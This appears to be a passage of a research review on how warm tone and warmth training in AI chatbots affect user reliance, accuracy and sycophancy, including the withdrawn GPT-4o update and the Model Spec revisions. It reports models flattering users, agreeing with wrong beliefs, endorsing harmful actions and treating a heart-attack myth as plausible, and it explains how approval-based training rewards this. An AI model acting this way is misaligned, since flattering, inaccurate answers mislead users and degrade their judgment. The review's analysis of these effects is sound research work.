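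- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- The actual score is 68 with either tone.

They then express each loss as a share of the most that good judgment could add to the baseline:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

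With the neutral tone, the person follows the AI 42 times. At best, they would accept all 40 correct pieces of advice and two wrong ones, for a score of 88. The reliance loss is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, and the discrimination loss is 20 ÷ 20, or 100%. With the warm tone, the person follows the AI 50 times, so at least 10 of those decisions are wrong and the best possible score is 80. The reliance loss rises to 50% and the discrimination loss falls to 60%. In both cases the losses add up to 110%, which exceeds 100% because the person scores below the baseline.

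Discrimination loss falls with the warm tone because people who follow the AI in nearly every disagreement have fewer chances to choose badly, so the fall is not evidence that warmth improves their judgment. With the neutral tone, the person follows the AI in 42 of the 60 disagreements. Choosing those 42 at random would give an expected score of 64, and the person's judgment adds four right answers. At the warm tone's reliance level, random choices would give about 66.7, and the person's judgment adds only 1.3.

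These figures also assume that every error is detectable. If the AI's wrong answers looked exactly like its right ones, the best policy would be to follow it in every disagreement, and the person would under-rely on it with either tone. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate lower and upper bounds for the benchmark when an experiment cannot show exactly what a rational person could have noticed.

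Their re-analysis of an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others shows why the distinction is useful. People answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not detectably improve people's own answers, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, and a general warning to be skeptical would not have fixed that.

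### A warm assistant that argued against experts

The flood-barrier experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* also tested whether warmth makes people defer to an AI. Participants read that an expert panel had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and made the decision and the rating again.

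Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. Half the participants saw them in a neutral tone and half in a warm one, with greetings, praise and emojis. Within each half, the assistant explained the arguments either in general terms or with references to the participant's job, studies or hobbies:

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of approvers who switched to rejection |
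|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, general | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, confidence in the experts fell 7.7 points less with the warm, general assistant than with the neutral, general one (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3). Tailoring alone had almost the same effect. Yet the assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the neutral, general one. Warmth had no detectable effect when averaged over the tailored and general versions.

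The researchers suspect both the emojis and the praise, which may have looked like an attempt to persuade, but they tested neither idea. The warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for readability. Because rewriting the answers in a warm tone also made them more readable, the adjustment can't show whether warmth or readability mattered.

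Reliance was high with every version. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 57% changed their minds after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it moved toward the experts. The share who switched did not differ detectably between versions, but this does not rule out an effect of tone. For the general assistants, the raw figures are compatible with anything from warmth lowering the switching rate by about 19 percentage points to raising it by about 13.

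Warmth had not detectably changed trust, and trust did not explain the effect of tone either. The estimated effect of warmth through trust was close to zero for both persuasion and reliance. People who reported more "competent trust" did follow the assistant more often, but that scale measured whether they saw the assistant as honest, unbiased and having integrity, which is closer to the moral side of warmth than to ability.

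The experiment measures reliance but not calibration, so it can't show whether participants relied on the assistant too much. Because the experts and the assistant both offered opinions about an imaginary project, there was no correct decision to use in judging whether participants who switched had made a mistake or corrected one.

### Greetings in a trivia game

In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that warm phrases slightly increase reliance. They had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents. Players saw a question and the start of an agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent or decide to look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up. The points did not affect their pay.

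The agents expressed the same degrees of certainty, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised its perceived warmth by 33% on average, perceived competence by 8% and reliance by 1.68%. The effect on reliance ranged from 2.87% for "I'm happy to help!" to a statistically insignificant 0.13% for "I'm here to help."

The study is better known for a much larger figure, that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. The researchers grouped players by how the greetings had changed their impression of the agent and compared reliance between the groups, so this figure does not measure the effect of a greeting. Players who had decided to rely on an agent may have rated it as more competent afterward. The correlation between perceived competence and reliance was 0.96, but grouping people removes much of the individual disagreement,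 as it does in surveys of human groups.

The small effect of greetings is compatible with the flood-barrier experiment, which was not sensitive enough to detect a change of one or two percent. Each trivia player compared both agents over 60 questions, so differences between players mattered less. In the flood-barrier experiment, each participant talked to one assistant and then made one decision.

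The greetings raised perceived competence in the trivia game, whereas the warm style in the flood-barrier experiment did not raise trust. The task could also help explain this difference, because trivia players could judge only the agent's manner, while people discussing the flood barrier could weigh the agent's arguments. Another possible reason is that a short greeting may seem polite, while praise and emojis in every answer may seem manipulative. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to use the same greetings in a task where people can see the answers and in one where they can't.

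### Right and wrong answers in a warm tone

Researchers studying calibration need to vary tone and accuracy in the same experiment. Yazan and colleagues did this when they compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one. Each person answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first showed they could recognize themselves in a mirror. The chatbot gave the right answer to three and a plausible wrong answer to the other three. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

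People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. The estimated odds ratio was about 2.1, which would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67%. The warm tone seems to have had nearly the same effect on agreement with right answers (odds ratio about 1.9), though this second effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

Yazan and colleagues emphasize the effect on wrong answers because only that effect was statistically significant. But the estimates are too similar to show that warmth affects wrong answers more than right ones. They look more like the invented example, in which a warm tone makes people follow both right and wrong advice. Overall accuracy did not detectably change, as one might expect when the chatbot is right exactly half the time.

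The warm tone did not significantly reduce accuracy, even on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. This may be because each question had four options, so some people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Relying on the chatbot more would not have made these people less accurate.

The analysis also adjusted for participants' confidence, their trust in chatbots, and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its tone could have influenced the ratings. The odds ratios are therefore less trustworthy than a simple comparison of the two randomly assigned groups would be.

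Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they decided whether to trust it. Three said it made them more trusting, and four saw it as a drawback. One of the four complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite its cheerful manner. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth works subconsciously, but participants may have noticed the tone and not thought it worth mentioning.

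Yazan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Takehiro Takayanagi and others that had a similar result. People trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Extroversion is not quite the same as warmth, since a pushy salesman can be extroverted without seeming kind.

### The cost of over-reliance

Over-reliance can do harm even when nobody has tried to make an AI likable. In a 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil, Cassandra Grützner and Philipp Schreck, people followed AI advice even when it contradicted clear evidence. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, this harmed both them and others. People who trusted the AI more in that situation were more likely to rely on it. The experiment concerned AI advice in general, so it shows that misplaced trust can do harm, but not that warmth causes such trust.

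People can over-rely on a chatbot even when they have a way to check its answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 of the 199 participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult the websites. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect of people who follow advice regardless of its quality. One participant wrote that they use ChatGPT all day and "kind of blindly trust it".

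Even when people checked the chatbot's answer, they often looked for a page that agreed with it, because it was the first answer they had seen. Some were satisfied with a single supporting website. This may be why visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy.

### Under-reliance and cold systems

People also reject good advice. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though the model was far more accurate than people, and explanations did not solve the problem.

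Their own participants showed a related pattern. People who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot were much less likely to answer correctly when it was right, and more likely to when it was wrong. Their suspicion therefore seems to have made them more likely to reject the chatbot's answers in general, rather than helping them spot its errors. However, participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question difficult because they had already found a source that contradicted the chatbot.

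Coldness could plausibly cause under-reliance, but these experiments do not test it. Even Yazan and colleagues' neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm. Kadambi and colleagues included a cold one, but they measured stated trust rather than reliance, and people might still have followed its advice if it was useful.

A proper test would give people right and wrong answers from chatbots that seem cold, neutral or warm. If coldness causes under-reliance, people should reject more right answers from the cold chatbot. They would probably reject more of its wrong answers too, so a cold manner might protect users of an inaccurate system.

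The reason a program seems cold would also matter. Suspicion makes sense if the program works for an insurance company, even if people then reject some correct advice, but people can't judge a medical program's accuracy or purpose from its curt sentences.

### Stating uncertainty

One remedy for over-reliance is to have the AI express uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions, and a fourth group had no AI. In the first group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". In the second, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The third group saw the answers without any such phrase.

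When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, people became less confident in its answers, were less likely to agree with them, and gave more accurate answers themselves. A further analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues add that people who used the AI were still less accurate overall than those who did not.

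That last result is less surprising given the system's accuracy. An AI that is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions does no better than guessing, so almost anything that made people ignore it would have helped. The researchers also added the uncertain phrases at random, regardless of whether the answer was right, so the phrases could make people more skeptical of the answers that included them but could not help people identify the errors.

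If a system is right 95% of the time, random expressions of doubt would mostly steer people away from correct answers. Stated uncertainty can improve calibration only if the system expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. This condition is hard to meet, since language models were overconfident in several studies that Kim and colleagues cite.

The exact wording of an answer has a large effect on whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A developer who wanted to convey a 75% chance that an answer is right could easily choose a phrase that leads nearly everyone to ignore it.

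People can also interpret the same phrase differently depending on which system uses it. In a second trivia experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared an agent that usually sounded certain with one that usually sounded unsure. When both made the same moderately confident statements, people relied on the usually unsure agent about five percentage points more often. They apparently judged each agent's confidence relative to how certain it usually sounded.

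A company that trained its chatbot to admit doubt might also lose users to a rival that did not, even if both chatbots were equally accurate. Players rated the doubtful agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5 and the confident agent's at 3.35. While 74% were willing to work with the confident agent again, 39.8% were willing to work with the doubtful one. Since players never saw the answers, they were judging the agents largely by how confident they sounded.

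Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person phrases based on Kim and colleagues' results. It also warns that remedies for over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with the people who will use the product.

### Accuracy figures, explanations and pauses

Another remedy is to tell people how accurate the AI is. Guo and colleagues re-analyzed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw the AI's verdict with a statement of how accurate the AI was, while others saw it with a heatmap highlighting the words that influenced the verdict. People who saw the accuracy statement performed better.

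The reliance loss was similar in both groups, but the discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues infer that the figure helped people see when the AI was likely to be better than they were. How it helped is unclear, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review. Perhaps seeing it led people to follow the AI when they felt least sure of their own answer.

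The experiment is also a limited test of calibration, because the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake reviews that participants would, on average, have done better by always following it. An accuracy figure might be less useful when a person and an AI are about equally good at a task, because the person then has to work out which cases each of them is likely to get right.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But the explanations did not make people detectably better at recognizing the AI's mistakes. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI, which helped because its advice was usually worth following.

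That suggests giving explanations only to people who trust the AI too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this by showing supporting explanations when a user's trust was low, and it also tested forced pauses to reduce over-reliance. Adapting the AI's behavior to the user's trust reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. These are the largest improvements, so they do not show what a typical user would gain. A real product would also have to estimate each user's trust, and a company could use that estimate to push hesitant users toward whatever it wanted them to accept.

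People can also commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and others, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, either before seeing an AI's prediction or while seeing it. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues question this conclusion because the best achievable scores differed between the groups. Equal accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that both groups used the advice equally well.

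### What users can do themselves

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who were more familiar with chatbot terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" were more likely to find the right answer, but only when the chatbot was wrong. They were no more likely to check, so they may have been better at judging what they found. In the flood-barrier experiment, however, people who reported more knowledge of AI followed the assistant more often, even though they rated its honesty lower. Self-reported knowledge may partly measure how confident people are.

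People who generally consulted other AI systems were also more accurate, while visiting ordinary websites was not associated with better accuracy. However, these people did no better than usual on the questions where they used other AI systems more. The habit may therefore be a sign of a careful or skilled user, and recommending it to everyone might not improve their accuracy. Two chatbots can also draw on the same misleading web page, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that either is right.

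## What training a model to be warm does to accuracy and judgment

Training a language model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, especially when the user is sad or mistaken. In the main experiment, five models gave about seven more wrong answers per 100 questions after warmth training, while models trained to sound cold did about as well as before or better. In other experiments, people who talked to models that took their side became surer that they were right, and trusted those models more than ones that disagreed.

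### Rewriting answers in a warmer style

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warm manner changes the substance of what a model writes. They started with a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users and picked 1,617, spread evenly across factual questions, advice, creative writing, technical help, refusals and other requests. GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 answers in a warmer style. The researchers used the rewritten answers to fine-tune, or further train, GPT-4o itself and four open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

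An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists the instructions for the rewriting. GPT-4o had to keep every fact and avoid emojis and greetings. It also had to express empathy, offer reassurance, write as if to a trusted friend, and acknowledge and validate the user's feelings.

Validating someone's feelings is a different kind of warmth from the praise and emojis in the flood-barrier experiment. It is closer to agreeing with them than saying hello is, so the training results may not apply to a model that is merely cheerful.

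To check that the training had made the models warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues used a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new answers warmer. The warmth scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

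### More wrong answers

The models gave open-ended answers to 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with those of human judges.

Before warmth training, the models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average increase at 7.4 points.

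The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase was below 10 on all four tasks, so the larger figures presumably describe particular models or types of message. The relative increase was still large, averaging 60% across tasks. For example, a rise from 4 wrong answers in 100 to 9 is only five points, but it more than doubles the number of mistakes.

The web summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label it a hoax, but a warm model described coughing as "an interesting response" and treated the idea as plausible. A user who believed it might delay calling an ambulance.

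### Sad users and mistaken users

People often tell a chatbot how they feel or what they already believe, so Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence to each question. The sentence expressed an emotion, described the user's relationship with the model or stated how much was at stake. In some versions they also added a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

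| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| The user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single emotion, while anger and happiness had no detectable effect. This pattern would make sense if the models had learned a human habit of sparing the feelings of someone who is already upset.

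Warmth training worsened sycophancy that was already present, since the original models also made more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer. The 11-point gap between the warm and original models overstates the increase, because the warm models were already about 7 points less accurate on plain questions. Only about 4 points reflect additional agreement with the user.

### Whether warmth was the cause

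Almost any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers tried to rule out that explanation. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The models therefore seem to have kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. A developer who ran only the standard tests would probably have missed the change.

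The warm answers were shorter on average (734 characters compared with 877), and shorter answers tended to be less accurate. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning itself had caused the warm models' loss of accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

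However, the cold answers were also direct and concise. Directness may protect accuracy regardless of warmth, and the experiment did not include a model that was both warm and direct. The comparison is also less exact for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train its cold version more gently to keep it stable, while they used identical settings for both styles in the open models.

Telling a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. Accuracy fell most when users stated wrong beliefs, by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. Companies that set a chatbot's personality with written instructions may therefore avoid most of the loss in accuracy on plain questions, but not when a user is mistaken.

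All five models date from 2024, and developers of commercial chatbots may use more sophisticated training than Ibrahim and colleagues did. They acknowledge that their tests could overstate the problem if people rarely combine personal disclosures with factual questions. They also think the tests could understate it, because companion apps may train on far more emotional conversations than the study used.

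### Models that take the user's side

Flattery is harder to spot in advice about a quarrel than in an answer to a factual question, because the user usually can't look up whether the advice is right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of sycophancy, in which a model endorses the user's actions rather than a factual claim.

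They first compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. When users described harmful behavior, such as lying or forging a signature, the models affirmed it 47% of the time. These rates cover only answers that clearly took a side. For the 6,560 statements describing harmful behavior, the models gave a median of 1,432 such answers each.

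The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these users were in the wrong, but the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the models had only two verdicts to choose from, so random guessing would have produced about the same result. Including posts from people who were in the right would have shown whether the models were biased toward the user or bad at judging quarrels.

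### What agreement does to people's judgment

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effect on users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or a person. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds.

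Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the reply's quality, their trust in its source and how likely they were to use it again. The table shows the estimated effect of supportive replies, compared with critical ones, on scales of about seven points:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
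|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgment were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the conflict than they could learn from a short story. The effects were still considerable for a single conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

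The experiments had no neutral group because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as support. They compared support only with criticism, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic.

This matters most for the real conflicts, where nobody knew who was at fault. The researchers had told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. The critical version may have persuaded some people to apologize when they had done nothing wrong, so a greater willingness to apologize isn't always better judgment. The imagined conflicts at least have the Reddit verdict as an outside standard, although it reflects the views of one online community.

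### Why a flattering model seems trustworthy

The questions about moral trust included whether the AI was considerate and genuine and had goodwill. These traits are close to warmth in the stereotype content model. People thought an AI had better intentions when it took their side, as that model would predict, since an ally's interests appear to match one's own. They also thought it was more capable and dependable, even though agreeing with someone takes no particular skill.

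A friendly tone mattered much less. Half the replies in the first experiment sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, but the tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The friendly tone reduced the extra moral trust that people placed in supportive replies by an estimated 0.57 points, though the confidence interval only just excluded zero. So removing the friendly phrases from a sycophantic chatbot would probably do little to protect its users.

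In the second experiment, participants rated a reply lower on moral trust (by 1.09 points) and on trust in its ability (by 0.56) if they thought an AI had written it, but support from an AI still affected their judgment about as much as support from a person. The effect was stronger for people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the supportive model as "fair" or "honest".

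The ratings of future use are only intentions. After one conversation, people may not yet know whether the advice will cost them a friend.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it had released the week before. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI had meant the update to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective.

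A copy of the announcement on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Simon Willison found this explanation thin but welcomed a longer one in May. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that problems with a model's personality should be "launch blocking", or serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for very personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for the company.

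OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company thinks went wrong, since it had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. It is weaker evidence that warmth makes models inaccurate, because the company changed the model's personality in several ways at once and its account includes no comparison of the two versions' accuracy.

The problem also went beyond one update. Cheng and colleagues tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and used it to generate the supportive replies to the imagined conflicts. Its responses already described people as being in the right when the Reddit community disagreed.

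### How approval can reward flattery

To train a chatbot on user feedback, a developer usually collects people's ratings of answers, trains a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjusts the chatbot so that the second model predicts high ratings for its answers. The accuracy of an answer affects this training only if it affects the ratings.

Suppose that an agreeable answer gains g points in the average rating, and that a mistake costs c points if the user notices it, which happens with probability p. A wrong but agreeable answer will then beat a correct but unwelcome one whenever:

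g > p × c

If agreeing with users raises ratings by half a point, about what Cheng and colleagues found for quality ratings in real conversations, and a noticed mistake lowers them by two points, then users have to catch more than a quarter of the mistakes for accuracy to earn higher ratings than agreement. They might catch that many in computer code, which fails when it is wrong. They are much less likely to do so in advice about a quarrel, when they have told only their own side of the story.

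OpenAI's plan to value long-term satisfaction could work when users eventually discover that an answer was wrong, because p then rises over time. But someone who loses a friend after following bad advice may blame the friend rather than the advice, in which case waiting for later feedback would not help.

Claude shows a similar pattern across topics. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions, according to a passage Willison quotes from the company's research. Users can rarely prove an answer wrong on either subject, although they may also simply want support when they discuss them.

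*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* responding to Cheng and colleagues, describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. It accepts that their experiments establish an effect on users, but says questions remain about the methods and interpretation. The experiments did not train any models on the participants' ratings, so they show that an incentive for sycophancy exists, but not how much of today's sycophancy it caused.

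Feedback cannot fully explain the warm models' mistakes, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models by giving them warmer examples to imitate, not by rewarding them for pleasing people. The researchers suggest two possible explanations. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn from human writing to associate warmth with evasion. Alternatively, earlier training on human ratings may have created this association, and the fine-tuning then strengthened it.

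### Whether warmth and accuracy can be separated

A single answer can be both warm and accurate. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies that sounded like a close friend but told people they were in the wrong. Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot gave the same answers as their neutral one. In both cases, the researchers decided what the answer would say before adding the tone.

Ibrahim and colleagues made their training examples by rewriting messages in a warmer style, yet the models trained on them became less accurate. Models may therefore lose accuracy when they have to work out an answer and sound warm at the same time. If so, a developer could have a neutral model write each answer and a second model rewrite it in a friendlier style. This would cost more and could introduce new mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues checked only 50 of their rewritten messages against the originals, so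 it is unclear how often rewriting introduces mistakes.

They propose changing the training instead. One option is to reward warmth and accuracy together, so that answers that are kind but wrong earn no reward. Another is to train on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Their own training examples came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which may have included few cases where the model had to correct someone who was upset. Neither proposal has results yet. OpenAI stated that a warmer GPT-5 was no more flattering in its internal tests, but the statement did not cover the model's accuracy.

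### Changing a trait inside the model

Anthropic's persona vectors offer a way to adjust a model's character without retraining it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers describe a trait in ordinary language, such as sycophancy, and use the description to collect activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector:

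persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

They can then add some multiple of this vector while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + α × persona vector

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Developers can also use the vector to check whether fine-tuning has made a model more sycophantic before they release it. Other researchers have made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five main dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and found they could combine them to adjust several traits at once.

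Whether this could make a model warm but not sycophantic depends on how much the warmth and sycophancy vectors overlap. If they are at right angles, suppressing sycophancy doesn't move the model along the warmth vector. If the angle between them is 60°, each step away from sycophancy is also half a step away from warmth, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5.

Researchers could measure this angle in the four open models that Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned. They could then suppress sycophancy in the warm versions and check whether the extra mistakes disappeared and whether people still found the answers warm. Both checks are necessary because a method that improved accuracy only by making the model cold again would not have separated warmth from sycophancy.

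### What developers ask of their models

In published documents on how their models should behave, two leading developers now say more about caring for people than about sounding friendly. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. By good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them in real situations. This standard concerns the model's aims, so a model could meet it by telling a user something unwelcome.

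OpenAI has moved further from its earlier position. Its February 2025 Model Spec gave ChatGPT a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" default style, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The October 2026 version instead has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation.

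In this version of the Model Spec, care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This has little to do with tone, and doing reliable work is closer to competence than to warmth. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules about style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

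The new Spec also addresses the incentive behind flattery. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most. For example, a user who wants to send an angry email might regret it later, and the model can point this out. But it should not decide for the user what they would want after reflection. OpenAI is trying to avoid both flattery and paternalism, and a model that corrects its users too eagerly could become paternalistic.

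Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks OpenAI cut too much. The new version removes or reduces instructions for the model to be kind and curious and to love humanity. OpenAI called this retiring style guidance, but he objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He also sees a growing contrast, with OpenAI relying on principles of action and Anthropic on character.

The disagreement matters for accuracy if kindness affects more than a model's phrasing. A model that is kind because it cares what happens to the user has a reason to correct a dangerous mistake, while one that has only learned to sound kind may not. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models only to sound kind, so their results are a reason for caution about teaching a warm style, but little evidence of what happens when a developer trains a model to care.

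Publishing principles for a model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. OpenAI was already using its Model Spec when it trained the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. When OpenAI tested its later GPT-5 models against an earlier version of the Spec, they scored in the mid-to-high 80s, where 100 is full compliance. A model with a high overall score can still comply poorly in one area, such as conversations with people who are upset.
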